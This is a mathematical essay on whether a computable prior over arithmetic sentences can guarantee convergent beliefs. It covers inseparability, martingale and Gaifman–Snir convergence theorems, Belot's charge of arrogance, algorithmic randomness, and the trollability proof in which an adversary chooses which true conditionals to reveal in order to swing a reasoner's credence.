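# Whether a computable prior can guarantee convergence when the evidence includes logical combinations of observations

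## The question and the ideas it rests on

Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for every statement under consideration and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. According to *Testing for Priors*, almost all Bayesians accept that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and should change by a rule called conditioning. These two norms allow many different starting probabilities. One natural further demand is that an algorithm should be able to compute the starting probabilities. Another is that beliefs should converge, which means roughly that the probability of each statement should approach a fixed value as evidence accumulates.

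Whether these demands are compatible depends on what counts as evidence. In *Radical Probabilism*, an essay on alternatives to Bayesian updating, Abram Demski (2020) remarked that no computable prior has convergence guarantees for "sufficiently rich" observables, which include logical combinations of observations. Demski called this a theorem with a lot of caveats. Solomonoff induction, a scheme for predicting sequences, might avoid the problem because it is not computable. Restricting the observables also avoids it, for instance by conditioning on the order in which statements arrive and not just on their truth. But Demski suspected that all such solutions would "either be really dumb, or uncomputable". Demski made the remark in passing, without a proof, and most of its terms need to be defined before anyone can judge it.

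### Priors, conditioning and odds

A *prior* is the probability assignment a reasoner holds before any evidence. *Conditioning*, also called Bayesian updating, is the rule for what happens next. On learning a statement E, the reasoner replaces the probability of every statement X by

P(X given E) = P(X and E) / P(E).

The rule is defined only if P(E) is above zero. It sets the probability of every possibility in which E is false to zero and scales up the other probabilities in proportion so that they sum to 1.

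When a fair coin is tossed independently, tosses 7 and 9 have four possible pairs of results, each with probability 1/4. Suppose the reasoner learns that if toss 7 was heads, toss 9 was tails. This rules out only the pair with two heads, leaving three pairs with probability 1/3 each. Toss 7 is heads in one of these pairs and toss 9 is tails in two, so the probability of heads on toss 7 falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the probability of tails on toss 9 rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

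*Odds* make such changes easier to follow. The odds of X are P(X)/P(not X), and conditioning multiplies them by a single factor:

new odds of X = old odds of X × P(E given X) / P(E given not X).

Here the conditional statement had an even chance of being true if toss 7 was heads, and was certain to be true if toss 7 was tails. The factor is therefore 1/2, and the odds of heads fall from 1:1 to 1:2. In general, learning "if A then B" never raises the probability of A, and it lowers it unless that probability was already 0 or 1, or B was already certain given A.

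### Simple and compound observables

An *observable* is a statement that the reasoner may learn and condition on. Suppose two reasoners have the same prior about the coin. The first reads the toss results in order. After it reads the seventh result, its probability of heads on toss 7 is either 1 or 0, and it stays there. The second may also receive *compound observables*, which are statements built from simpler ones with "and", "or", "not" or "if...then".

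The second reasoner is in a much more exposed position. Suppose toss 7 was in fact heads, but nobody has reported it yet. An informant looks through the later tosses, picks out ten that came up tails, and for each one reports that if toss 7 was heads, that toss was tails. All ten reports are true. Each one halves the odds of heads on toss 7, which end at 1:1024, a probability below a tenth of a percent. The reasoner has made no mistake in applying the rule and has heard nothing false, and is now nearly certain of something false. (A reasoner who modelled how the informant chose the reports would do better, but conditioning on the bare truth of a statement ignores where the statement came from.)

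In the coin example, a direct report of toss 7 easily resolves the problem, so the interesting cases are those in which no such report ever comes.

### What makes a prior computable

The demand for computability has a history in philosophy. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) recounts that Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic to have probabilities that are in some sense accessible and a language rich enough for science. He compared such a logic to the design of a learning machine, which has to be able to work out its own probabilities.

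Real numbers can have infinitely many digits, so working out a probability means approximating it. A prior P is *computable* if a single algorithm, given any sentence X and any whole number n, returns a fraction within 2^-n of P(X) after finitely many steps. A large enough n gives any accuracy needed. Mercier and colleagues use the same definition.

The definition does not supply a way to decide whether a probability is above 1/2. If P(X) differs from 1/2, a close enough approximation will reveal it. But if P(X) is exactly 1/2, the approximations will stay at or near 1/2, and an observer can never rule out a difference too small to have shown up yet.

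No algorithm can decide, for every computable number, whether it exceeds 1/2. Given any computer program, let r be 1/2 + 2^-t if the program halts at step t, and exactly 1/2 if it never halts. The number r is computable, because an algorithm can approximate it to within 2^-n by running the program for n steps and returning 1/2 if it has not halted by then. But we could use a general test for whether such numbers exceed 1/2 to determine which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

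However, a tolerant comparison is always possible. It approximates P(X) to within 1/8, then answers "high" if the result is above 1/2 and "low" otherwise. A statement with probability 3/4 or more always gets "high", and one with probability below 3/8 always gets "low". The procedure always halts because it allows either answer for probabilities in between.

Conditioning on evidence E preserves computability as long as P(E) is above zero. The new probability of X is P(X and E) divided by P(E). Both numbers are computable, so an algorithm can compute their ratio to any accuracy. A reasoner who starts from a computable prior and has learned finitely many statements therefore still has computable beliefs.

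### Why mathematics is the test case

Uncertainty usually concerns the physical world, but it can also concern the result of a calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer whose algorithm is known. Someone may be unsure of its output because a coin toss they did not see determined the input. They may also be unsure because the computer is calculating, say, whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and they have not done the calculation themselves. They can resolve the first uncertainty by looking at the coin. The second is called *logical uncertainty*, and they can resolve it by thinking, without any new observation of the outside world.

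Standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts. If A implies B, P(A) can be no greater than P(B). Suppose the digit in question is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" mathematically implies that it is, so, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. But real reasoners find theorems one at a time, so Garrabrant and colleagues model them as receiving theorems from a slow deductive process.

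That makes mathematics a demanding source of evidence for a Bayesian. Theorems are true, they arrive over time, and each one brings unlimited logical combinations with it. Once B is a theorem, "if A then B" is a theorem for every A, including an A that nobody will ever prove or disprove. A direct report of A may never arrive to repair the damage, whereas the report of toss 7 could.

### Theorems, completions and inseparability

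Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard list of axioms for the natural numbers. It contains basic facts about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction. A sentence is a *theorem* if PA proves it, *refutable* if PA proves its negation, and *undecidable* if PA proves neither. So "2 + 2 = 4" is a theorem and "2 + 2 = 5" is refutable. Kurt Gödel showed that there are undecidable sentences, among them one that expresses the consistency of PA itself. (All of this takes for granted that the axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers.)

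A *completion* of PA is a consistent assignment of true or false to every sentence, with every theorem assigned true. Truth in the ordinary natural numbers is one completion. There are many others, because a completion can make an undecidable sentence either true or false, as long as the whole assignment is consistent.

A computer can list the theorems by going through all strings of symbols and checking which of them are proofs. Every theorem will eventually appear on the list, as will the negation of every refutable sentence, but a search for an undecidable sentence or its negation will run forever. *Inseparability* is the fact that no algorithm that always halts can output "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence, even if it may output either answer for undecidable sentences.

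Suppose S is such an algorithm. For any program M, let h(M) be the arithmetical sentence stating that M, run on its own text, halts with the output "yes". PA can check any finite computation step by step, and the lecture notes *Gödel, Tarski, Church* prove that PA derives the output of every program that halts. So if M run on its own text outputs "yes", h(M) is a theorem. If it outputs "no", h(M) is refutable, since PA also proves that a run has only one outcome.

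Now write a program D that takes the text of a program M, forms the sentence h(M), runs S on it, and outputs the opposite of what S answers. Since S always halts, so does D. Run D on its own text:

- If D outputs "yes", then h(D) is a theorem, so S answers yes, and D outputs "no".
- If D outputs "no", then h(D) is refutable, so S answers no, and D outputs "yes".

Either way there is a contradiction, so S cannot exist.

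Scott Aaronson gives essentially this argument in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* and credits a similar one to a 1967 textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene. In *A Symmetric Form of Gödel's Theorem* (1950), Kleene had already constructed two sets of numbers that no computable set separates, though a computer can list each one. He traced the construction to a 1936 method of Barkley Rosser's. The result does not depend on the full strength of PA. The lecture notes *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem* prove it for Q, a fragment of arithmetic whose axioms fit into a single sentence, and credit that version to Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson. Any algorithm that separated the theorems of PA from its refutable sentences would do the same for Q.

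### Why theorems have to arrive as evidence

A computable prior cannot be certain of every theorem from the start. If it were, every refutable sentence would have probability 0, because the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1. The tolerant comparison, which always halts, would then return "high" on every theorem and "low" on every refutable sentence. No algorithm can do this, because the theorems and the refutable sentences are inseparable.

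The argument still works if theorems are only required to have probability 3/4 or more, since refutable sentences then have probability 1/4 or less. So every computable prior that respects negation gives some theorem a probability below 3/4. With a finer approximation, the same reasoning applies to any threshold above 1/2.

Mercier and colleagues give a different proof that no computable prior can be certain of every theorem. Given such a prior, an algorithm could assign a truth value to each sentence in turn, always keeping the joint probability of its choices above zero. The resulting list would be a computable completion of PA, which would again separate theorems from refutable sentences. A *limit-computable* prior can be certain of all theorems. An algorithm approaches the values of such a prior by successive guesses, with no computable bound on the remaining error. Mercier and colleagues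 construct priors of this kind but find them useless for finite reasoners, who could never tell how far off the current guess was.

A computable reasoner must therefore learn theorems as evidence, like the results of coin tosses. The obvious way to do this and remain Bayesian is to put a prior on mathematics and update it on whatever someone proves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this approach and concludes that it captures mathematical intuition poorly unless one restricts the domain and crafts the prior carefully.

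### Propositional coherence

If a prior cannot respect everything PA proves, the usual standard of coherence is too high, and the question is what logic the prior can respect. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call a prior coherent with respect to a theory if it gives every theorem probability 1 and, whenever the theory proves two sentences incompatible, gives "one or the other is true" the sum of their probabilities. They describe this as the state of knowledge of someone who has thought forever.

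*Propositional coherence* requires the same two things, but only where the logic of "and", "or" and "not" settles the matter ("if A then B" counts as "not A, or B"). A sentence such as "A or not A" must have probability 1. If this logic alone rules out A and B both being true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). All other logical structure is ignored, so "Every number equals itself" is treated as a single unanalysed block that might be true or false. A reasoner can still draw simple conclusions, since one who has learned A and "if A then B" is certain of B. Mercier and colleagues suggest a requirement of this kind as a middle ground between knowing all theorems and knowing no logic.

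An algorithm can easily meet this standard, because truth tables are finite. For example, suppose an independent fair coin flip determines the truth of each sentence that is not a combination of others. The probability of a compound sentence is then the fraction of rows in its truth table where it is true. This prior is computable and propositionally coherent, but it gives "2 + 2 = 4" a probability of 1/2.

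Such a prior can be pictured as weight spread over *truth assignments*, each of which marks every unanalysed sentence true or false and so settles the compounds. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Haim Gaifman proved in 1964 that a prior coherent with respect to a theory corresponds to a measure over the completions of that theory. A propositionally coherent prior likewise corresponds to a measure over all truth assignments, including those in which 2 + 2 = 5. Learning a theorem removes the assignments that make it false and increases the weight of the rest to keep the total the same.

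The deleting never finishes. Suppose the prior gives every finite collection of theorems a positive joint probability, so that conditioning is always possible. After any finite number of theorems, the reasoner's beliefs are still computable and propositionally coherent, so the argument from inseparability applies again, and some theorem that has not yet arrived still has a probability below 3/4.

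## What it means to guarantee convergence

Demski's remark is about guaranteed convergence, which can mean several things. Beliefs can converge in one sense and not in another, and a guarantee may cover every possible stream of evidence or only nearly all of them. Several famous theorems guarantee that a Bayesian's beliefs converge, but none of them contradicts Demski's remark.

### Four things called convergence

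The weakest guarantee is that beliefs *settle*, meaning that the probability of a statement approaches some fixed value. Convergence *to the truth* also requires that value to be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) gives an example in which a belief settles without converging to the truth. Someone watches tosses of a coin that favours either heads or tails two to one, and wants to know which side it favours and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal the bias. The probability that the coin is a nickel will also settle, but not at 0 or 1, because a dime with the same bias produces the same tosses.

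*Merging* means that when two people with different priors see the same evidence, the largest gap between their probabilities, taken over all statements, shrinks to zero. *Accurate prediction* means that the probabilities for the next observation approach the true chances, which the coin-watcher achieves without ever identifying the nickel.

Two reasoners' probabilities can merge without settling on a fixed value. In *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, Gaifman and Snir (1982) imagine observations that alternate between yes and no, and ask at each stage whether the next one will be a yes. Any sensible reasoner's probability keeps moving between nearly 1 and nearly 0, but the probabilities of two such reasoners stay close to each other.

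Demski's remark concerns settling. A prior that cannot guarantee even this cannot guarantee convergence to the truth either.

### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

Demski illustrates the failure to settle with a coin. Suppose a reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 2/3 and that it is 1/3, and finds them equally likely. The coin is in fact fair. Each head is twice as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, so it doubles the odds of the first, and each tail halves them. After any number of tosses,

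odds of the first hypothesis = 2^(heads − tails).

The base-2 logarithm of the odds therefore rises by one with each head and falls by one with each tail. Since the coin is fair, this is a simple random walk, which with probability one passes every level infinitely often. So the reasoner's probability for the first hypothesis gets arbitrarily close to 1, then arbitrarily close to 0, and keeps alternating in this way forever.

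The reasoner is also rarely uncertain between the swings. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which makes the odds about 2^100 to 1 in one direction or the other. The reasoner's probability then has only about a 6% chance of lying between 1% and 99%. Its predictions are also poor, since it nearly always gives heads a chance close to 2/3 or 1/3.

Any two biases symmetric about 1/2 produce the same behaviour, with a different step size. If the biases are not symmetric, the walk drifts and belief settles on the false hypothesis whose bias is closer to 1/2.

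The assumption of *realizability* excludes such cases. It means that the prior gives positive probability to the process that actually generates the data. That probability can be very small. Suppose the reasoner had given the fair coin one chance in a million. One head and one tail together have probability 1/4 under the fair coin and 2/9 under either rival, so each such pair favours the fair coin by a factor of 9/8. If heads and tails come up equally often, the fair coin becomes more probable than both rivals combined by toss 236.

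### Three strengths of guarantee

The strongest guarantee covers every stream of true evidence, and it is available for easy questions. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) notes that a hypothesis about finitely many observations poses no difficulty, because belief reaches the truth once those observations are in.

A weaker guarantee is that convergence happens *with probability one*, according to the prior itself. The reasoner is then certain that it will converge, although convergence may fail on some streams. An intermediate guarantee is that convergence happens on every stream that passes certain algorithmic tests of randomness.

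The reasoner with two coin hypotheses has the probability-one guarantee. Under either hypothesis, the law of large numbers implies that the frequency of heads tends to 1/3 or 2/3 with probability one, so the prior gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which belief oscillates forever. If the coin is actually fair, the guarantee still holds but is useless, because a fair coin produces one of those sequences with probability one. Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* uses a fair and a biased coin to illustrate *orthogonal* measures, each of which gives probability one to a set of sequences that the other gives probability zero.

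### The martingale theorem

The basic probability-one result goes back to Paul Lévy and Joseph Doob. It requires the prior to be *countably additive*, meaning the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Let H be any hypothesis that the complete infinite sequence of observations would settle. Then, with probability one according to the prior, the probability of H tends to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false. If the observations would not settle H, as with the nickel, its probability still tends to some limit with probability one.

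The proof starts from the fact that the probability of H before an observation equals the average of its possible values after conditioning on the result, weighted by how likely the reasoner thinks each result is. In the earlier example of two fair tosses, the reasoner asks whether "if toss 7 was heads, toss 9 was tails" is true. The answer is yes with probability 3/4, and the probability of heads on toss 7 then falls to 1/3. The answer is no with probability 1/4, and heads on toss 7 is then certain. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the same as the probability of heads before the question. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

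In a martingale, changes at different times are uncorrelated, so the expected square of the total change is the sum of the expected squares of the individual changes. If H starts at probability p, this sum is at most p(1 − p), and so at most 1/4, because probabilities stay between 0 and 1. The same bound applies to the changes over large swings, each running from a moment when the probability is at or below 1/3 to the next moment when it is at or above 2/3, or the reverse. Each swing changes the probability by at least 1/3, so it adds at least 1/9 to the sum. The expected number of swings is therefore at most 1/4 divided by 1/9, or 2.25, and the probability of infinitely many swings is zero. The same argument works for any other pair of levels, and a probability that does not swing forever between any two levels has a limit.

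The remaining step is to show that the limit is the truth value of H when the observations settle H. By countable additivity, for any small number ε, some hypothesis G about finitely many observations differs from H with probability less than ε. After those observations, the reasoner knows whether G is true. Its belief in H then differs from the truth value of G by at most the probability it still gives to G and H differing, which averages less than ε. Letting ε shrink to zero shows that the limit is the truth value of H.

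### Gaifman and Snir's theorem

Gaifman and Snir prove convergence for a language that contains arithmetic, so their theorem looks the most like a counterexample to Demski. The language has names for the natural numbers, symbols for addition and multiplication, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". It may have finitely many other mathematical symbols with fixed meanings. It also has finitely many empirical symbols, such as a predicate for "toss n is heads". A *world* determines what the empirical symbols apply to. The numbers and arithmetic are the same in every world.

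A prior in this setting is coherent in the sense defined earlier, but with provability replaced by truth in all worlds. It also satisfies the Gaifman condition, which relates the probability of "some n has this property" to the probabilities of its finite cases.

Evidence comes from a list of sentences, and the reasoner learns whether each one is true, in order. The list *separates* the worlds if any two different worlds disagree about at least one sentence on it. The list "toss 0 is heads", "toss 1 is heads" and so on does this if tosses are the only empirical matter. For a list that separates the worlds, the theorem has two parts:

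- For every sentence of the language, its probability given the first n answers tends to 1 in worlds where it is true and to 0 in worlds where it is false, except in a set of worlds to which the prior gives probability zero.
- If two priors give probability zero to the same sets of worlds, they merge. The largest difference between them over all sentences tends to zero, again with probability one.

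The hypothesis can be as complicated as the language allows, such as "from some point on, every toss is heads". The sentences on the list can also be compound, so compound observables do not by themselves prevent convergence. The informant described earlier picked out ten conditionals that had come true, whereas here the reasoner receives an answer to each question, yes or no. If toss 7 was heads, someone who tested "if toss 7 was heads, this toss was tails" on every later toss would soon get a "no", and a single "no" proves that toss 7 was heads. Gaifman and Snir also let the next question depend on the answers so far, and they show that this reduces to the case of a fixed list. In their framework, however, nobody chooses questions using facts the reasoner has not yet learned.

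Their prior also gives every true sentence of pure arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0, including the sentences that PA cannot decide. The theorem therefore covers a reasoner who is uncertain about coin tosses, but not one who is still learning arithmetic. Gaifman and Snir point out that no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment over the whole language, because it would define arithmetical truth, so no algorithm can compute it. When they call a prior computable (their word is "recursive"), they mean only that an algorithm can compute its values for quantifier-free combinations of empirical sentences. None of their priors is computable by the definition adopted earlier, which requires one algorithm to handle every sentence.

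Gaifman and Snir call their results "inner answers" because the claim that convergence has probability one relies on the same prior that needs justifying. They add that, without further assumptions, nobody can estimate how long convergence will take. They also prove that a prior must be harder to define if it gives positive probability to wider classes of consistent sentences.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

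Belot thinks that convergence theorems count against Bayesianism. Suppose a reasoner sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and wants to know whether it is eventually constant. Any finite string could begin a sequence that is eventually constant or one that is not. Belot's requirement is fairly weak. If the sequence is eventually constant, the reasoner's probability that it is should eventually stay at or above 1/2, and if it is not, that probability should eventually stay below 1/2.

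A prior is *open-minded* if, whatever the data so far, some continuation would bring the probability of "yes" to at least 1/2 and another would bring it below 1/2. For example, a prior could give half its weight to a fair coin and spread the other half over all the eventually constant sequences. An adversary can defeat this prior by showing 0s until the probability of "yes" is at least 1/2, then irregular bits until it falls below 1/2, then 0s again, and so on forever. A prior that is not open-minded also fails, because after some finite string its probability of "yes" stays on one side of 1/2 whatever comes next, and for some continuations that is the wrong side.

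So every prior fails on some sequences, and Belot shows that every finite string has a continuation on which the prior fails. The strongest kind of guarantee is therefore impossible for this question, even with the simplest observables. The argument applies to uncomputable priors as well, so the failure is not due to computability.

Belot shows that for open-minded priors, failure is also typical in a topological sense, which can be explained with a game. Two players take turns extending a string, each adding as many bits as they like. A set is *residual*, the topologist's term for overwhelmingly large, if the second player has a strategy that always lands the infinite result in it. Here the second player only has to add, at every turn, a string that pushes the probability above 1/2 and then one that pushes it below. The sequences that defeat the prior therefore form a residual set, even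 though the prior gives them probability zero. Belot grants that every open-minded method, Bayesian or not, fails this often, but objects that Bayesians have to be certain of succeeding. A person might reasonably adopt a prior and still suspect that it will fail, but no countably additive prior leaves room for that suspicion.

Belot considers two replies. A Bayesian might dismiss the troublesome sequences as sceptical fantasies, but observation eventually rules out every false sequence, which is not true of the usual sceptical fantasies. A Bayesian might instead forbid open-minded priors, but then someone studying a possibly chaotic physical system, and wondering whether its record is periodic, would have to be ready to decide irrevocably on finite data.

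I would not put much weight on the topological notion of size. Gong and colleagues cite a result that the sequences in which the running frequency of 1s swings all the way between 0 and 1 forever also form a residual set. By this standard, a typical record of coin tosses has no long-run frequency, and few people would want their prior to reflect that. The extent of the problem also depends on the question. Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* (2024) identifies several classes of problems for which convergence to the truth is topologically typical, including some in which the quantity to be learned depends almost continuously on the data.

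### Giving up countable additivity

The martingale theorem requires countable additivity, so one could try to restore modesty by dropping that requirement. In 2016 Adam Elga described a merely finitely additive prior under which failure to converge has probability one. Such a prior adds probabilities correctly for finite lists of exclusive events but not for infinite ones. In 2019 Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart described priors that give positive probability to every residual set of failures.

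Gong and colleagues reply that these priors fail in a worse way. They call a sequence *deceptive* for a hypothesis if the reasoner's belief converges to certainty in the wrong answer. On Belot's sequences the reasoner's opinion keeps changing, but on a deceptive one it settles just as it would if the reasoner had found the truth.

One of Nielsen and Stewart's constructions mixes two priors. An ordinary one gets weight y, and a peculiar one, which gives every residual set probability one, gets weight 1 − y. Let H be the hypothesis that the frequency of 1s swings between 0 and 1 forever. The ordinary prior gives H probability zero, and the peculiar prior gives it probability one. But for every n, the peculiar prior also gives probability one to a particular string of first n bits. Once the data depart from that string, the posterior depends only on the ordinary prior, so the probability of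 H drops to zero and stays there. The reasoner thus starts out giving H probability 1 − y, and gives the same probability to H being true and the reasoner becoming certain that it is false. Gong and colleagues conclude that this is not modesty, since the reasoner will act on the false certainty exactly as on a true one. Their argument rules out one way of avoiding Belot's charge, but it does not answer the charge against ordinary priors.

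Computability may also rule out merely finitely additive priors. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, proves that no such prior is computable on a countably generated space, meaning one whose events can all be built from a countable collection. Consider a lottery over the natural numbers in which each number has probability 0 but the set of all numbers has probability 1. An algorithm for this prior reads an infinite description of a set piece by piece, and must approximate the set's probability after finitely many pieces. Suppose it has read only that the set contains the numbers from 1 to m. The set could be all the numbers, with probability 1, or only those m, with probability 0. If the approximation must be less than 1/2 away from the true probability, no single answer works in both cases.

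This proof depends on descriptions being infinite. Sentences are finite, so an algorithm can read one to the end. If we consider only sets that are finite or leave out only finitely many elements, and describe each by a finite list and a label for its kind, then the lottery is easy to compute, because it assigns 0 to the finite sets and 1 to the others. So Lopez-Wild's theorem does not directly cover priors over sentences.

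This problem does not arise for propositionally coherent priors, which correspond to measures over truth assignments. A standard extension theorem, which Gaifman and Snir use for their own worlds, guarantees that these measures are countably additive, so the martingale theorem applies to them. A computable prior can still fail to converge on a stream of true theorems, because it may have given that stream probability zero.

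### What algorithmic randomness adds

A theorem that holds with probability one does not identify the exceptions. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024) takes up the worry that Bayesians are sure of converging to the truth only because they have arbitrarily assigned probability zero to all the failures. If the prior is computable, we can say more about which streams of observations lead to convergence.

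We cannot require a stream to have every property of probability one. Under a fair coin, each stream has probability zero, so differing from that stream is a property of probability one that the stream itself lacks. We therefore consider only properties that an algorithm can test. A *Martin-Löf test* for a computable prior P is a sequence of sets U1, U2, U3 and so on, with P(Un) at most 2^-n. A single algorithm generates all the sets by listing, for each one, finite strings whose continuations belong to it. A stream fails the test if it lies in every Un, and it is *Martin-Löf random* relative to P if it fails no test. There are only countably many algorithms, so the streams that fail at least one test have total probability zero. *Schnorr randomness* is slightly weaker because it uses only tests in which P(Un) is computable.

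The 2024 paper proves that the streams on which a computable prior converges to the truth coincide with standard classes of this kind. The streams on which it fails to converge are therefore those with some algorithmically detectable feature that the reasoner was certain not to see. In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) argue on this basis that computable probability theory is a fitting way to model realistic reasoners.

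This does not help the reasoner who has two coin hypotheses. *Testing for Priors* proves that a stream is Martin-Löf random for a mixture exactly when it is random for at least one of the mixture's components. Every stream that is random for this reasoner therefore has a limiting frequency of 1/3 or 2/3. A fair coin almost surely produces a stream with a limiting frequency of 1/2, which is not random for this reasoner.

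David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if Bob's prior gives positive probability to every event to which Alice's does, then Alice is certain that Bob's opinions will merge with hers. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer later proved the converse. Zaffora Blando shows that computable priors meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition whenever every stream that is random for Alice is also random for Bob, on either Martin-Löf's or Schnorr's definition. The condition fails if Alice is certain that a coin is fair and Bob is certain that heads has chance 1/3. The largest difference between their probabilities for the same event then stays at 1 forever, although both give positive probability to every finite string of results.

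Convergence has limits even when the truth is computable. *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) studies reasoners who estimate the parameters of a chance process. Under certain conditions, such a reasoner converges to every Schnorr-random parameter in a computable sense. But an effective version of David Freedman's inconsistency theorem shows that this can fail for some computable parameters.

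*Testing for Priors* also proposes using randomness tests to choose a prior. The reasoner writes an algorithm that lists the kinds of data that would be surprising, then looks for a prior that makes this list a Martin-Löf test. The paper states that a computable prior of this kind always exists. Its proof spreads probability over the tree of strings that the first stage of the list leaves open, splitting it equally at each fork. This works if every open branch continues forever, but a branch can also reach a dead end later, leaving no open continuation to receive its probability.

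Arithmetic provides a counterexample. Each truth assignment can be represented as a stream with one bit per sentence. Suppose every stage of the list contains all assignments that make some theorem of PA false. An algorithm can generate this list because it can generate the theorems. A matching prior would have to give the listed assignments probability zero, and therefore give every theorem probability one. No computable prior can do this, because the theorems of PA are computably inseparable from their negations.

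## The impossibility proof and its premises

Demski's 2016 post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* contains a short proof, credited mainly to Scott Garrabrant, that applies to any prior that is computable and propositionally coherent and gives no theorem of PA probability zero. If such a prior gives a sentence A a probability strictly between 0 and 1, then updating on some sequence of theorems brings that probability arbitrarily close to 0, and updating on another brings it arbitrarily close to 1. This is possible because, after any finite number of theorems, the prior still gives some theorem that has not yet arrived a probability below 1, which is enough for an adversary to keep moving the probability of A.

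Demski calls the condition about theorems *weak non-dogmatism*. He calls a reasoner *trollable* if someone can push its belief up and down without limit just by choosing which truths to reveal.

### Finding a theorem that the reasoner doubts

The proof first looks for a theorem B that the reasoner considers doubtful on the assumption that A is true. Since P(A) is above zero, an algorithm can approximate P(X given A) for any sentence X, and the tolerant comparison can rate each of these numbers "high" or "low" against 1/2, with an error of at most 1/8. It cannot separate theorems from refutable sentences, so it must make one of two mistakes:

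- It answers "low" on some theorem. Call that theorem B. Then P(B given A) is at most 5/8.
- It answers "high" on some refutable sentence C. Then P(C given A) is above 3/8. Let B be "not C", which is a theorem, and P(B given A) is below 5/8.

A finer approximation brings the bound as close to 1/2 as desired.

The adversary can get a suitable theorem B from the earlier proof of inseparability, without searching for one. If the tolerant comparison replaces the separator S in that proof, the sentence h(D) about the program D's own output amounts to "the comparison rates this sentence low, given A". If the comparison does rate it low, PA can check the computation and prove the sentence, which then serves as B. If the comparison rates it high, PA proves the sentence's negation, which serves as B instead.

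*Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics* (Cheng, 2022) gives the general definition of effective inseparability. Suppose two programs list non-overlapping sets of sentences, one containing every theorem and the other every refutable sentence. If the theorems and refutable sentences are inseparable, some sentence is in neither set. They are effectively inseparable if an algorithm can compute such a sentence from the two programs, as is the case for PA.

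### Turning the doubt into evidence

Since B is a theorem, "if A then B" is a theorem too. The adversary reports this conditional and keeps quiet about B. The conditional removes the possibility that A is true and B false, and leaves everything else in place:

P(A and (if A then B)) = P(A and B)

P(not A and (if A then B)) = P(not A)

Dividing the first line by the second gives the new odds of A:

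new odds of A = P(A and B) / P(not A) = old odds of A × P(B given A).

For example, suppose the reasoner starts with these beliefs:

| Possibility | Before | After learning "if A then B" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A and not B | 0.5 | 0 |
| not A | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Here P(B given A) is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The odds of A fall from 4 to 1.5, and belief in A falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The theorem depends on the axiom of choice, so learning of it may lower someone's confidence in that axiom. In Garrabrant's proof, by contrast, PA proves B without assuming A, but the reasoner does not know this and treats B as a risky prediction of A.

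After the report, the reasoner's beliefs still satisfy the theorem's conditions. They are computable because the conditional had positive probability. They are weakly non-dogmatic because joining any theorem to the conditional with "and" gives another theorem, which also had positive probability. The adversary can therefore find a new B and repeat the step. Because the factor is at most 5/8 each time, thirteen reports are enough to bring belief in A from 0.8 to below 1%. A single report, "if A then B1 and B2 and so on up to B13", would have the same effect.

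The adversary raises belief in A by applying the same step to "not A". It finds a theorem B that the reasoner doubts given that A is false, and reports "if not A then B". This multiplies the odds of "not A" by P(B given not A).

The number 1/2 only affects how fast this works. If the first two rows of the table began at 0.5 and 0.3, B would be more likely than not given A, but belief in A would still fall from 0.8 to about 0.71. A reader makes this point in the comments on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn presentation of the argument. Demski's follow-up *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* adds that the factors can even approach 1, provided their product tends to zero. The factors 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on meet this condition because the product of the first n is 1/(n + 1), but 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on do not, because their product never falls below 1/2.

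### Why the evidence has to be compound

If the adversary reported B itself, the odds of A would be multiplied by P(B given A)/P(B given not A), which can be above or below 1. Suppose that in the example B also has probability 0.375 given "not A". Then learning B leaves belief in A at 0.8. Learning "if A then B" lowers it to 0.6, and learning B afterwards restores it to 0.8. Learning the conditional can lower belief in A but never raise it, because the conditional is certain to be true if A is false.

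A commenter on *All Mathematicians are Trollable* asked what happens if every report of "if A then B" is followed by a report of "if not A then B". Together the two conditionals are equivalent to B, so each pair has the same effect as a report of B.

Some computable priors do converge when the evidence is simple. Consider again the prior that tosses an independent fair coin for the truth of each unanalysed sentence. Suppose the reasoner learns only theorems that are unanalysed sentences or negations of them. Any sentence X is built from finitely many unanalysed ones. Once the reasoner has heard about all of those that it will ever hear about, the probability of X stops changing. Belief in every sentence therefore settles, whatever the order of the reports. (It may settle badly. If PA proves two undecidable sentences equivalent, this reasoner can go on thinking them independent.)

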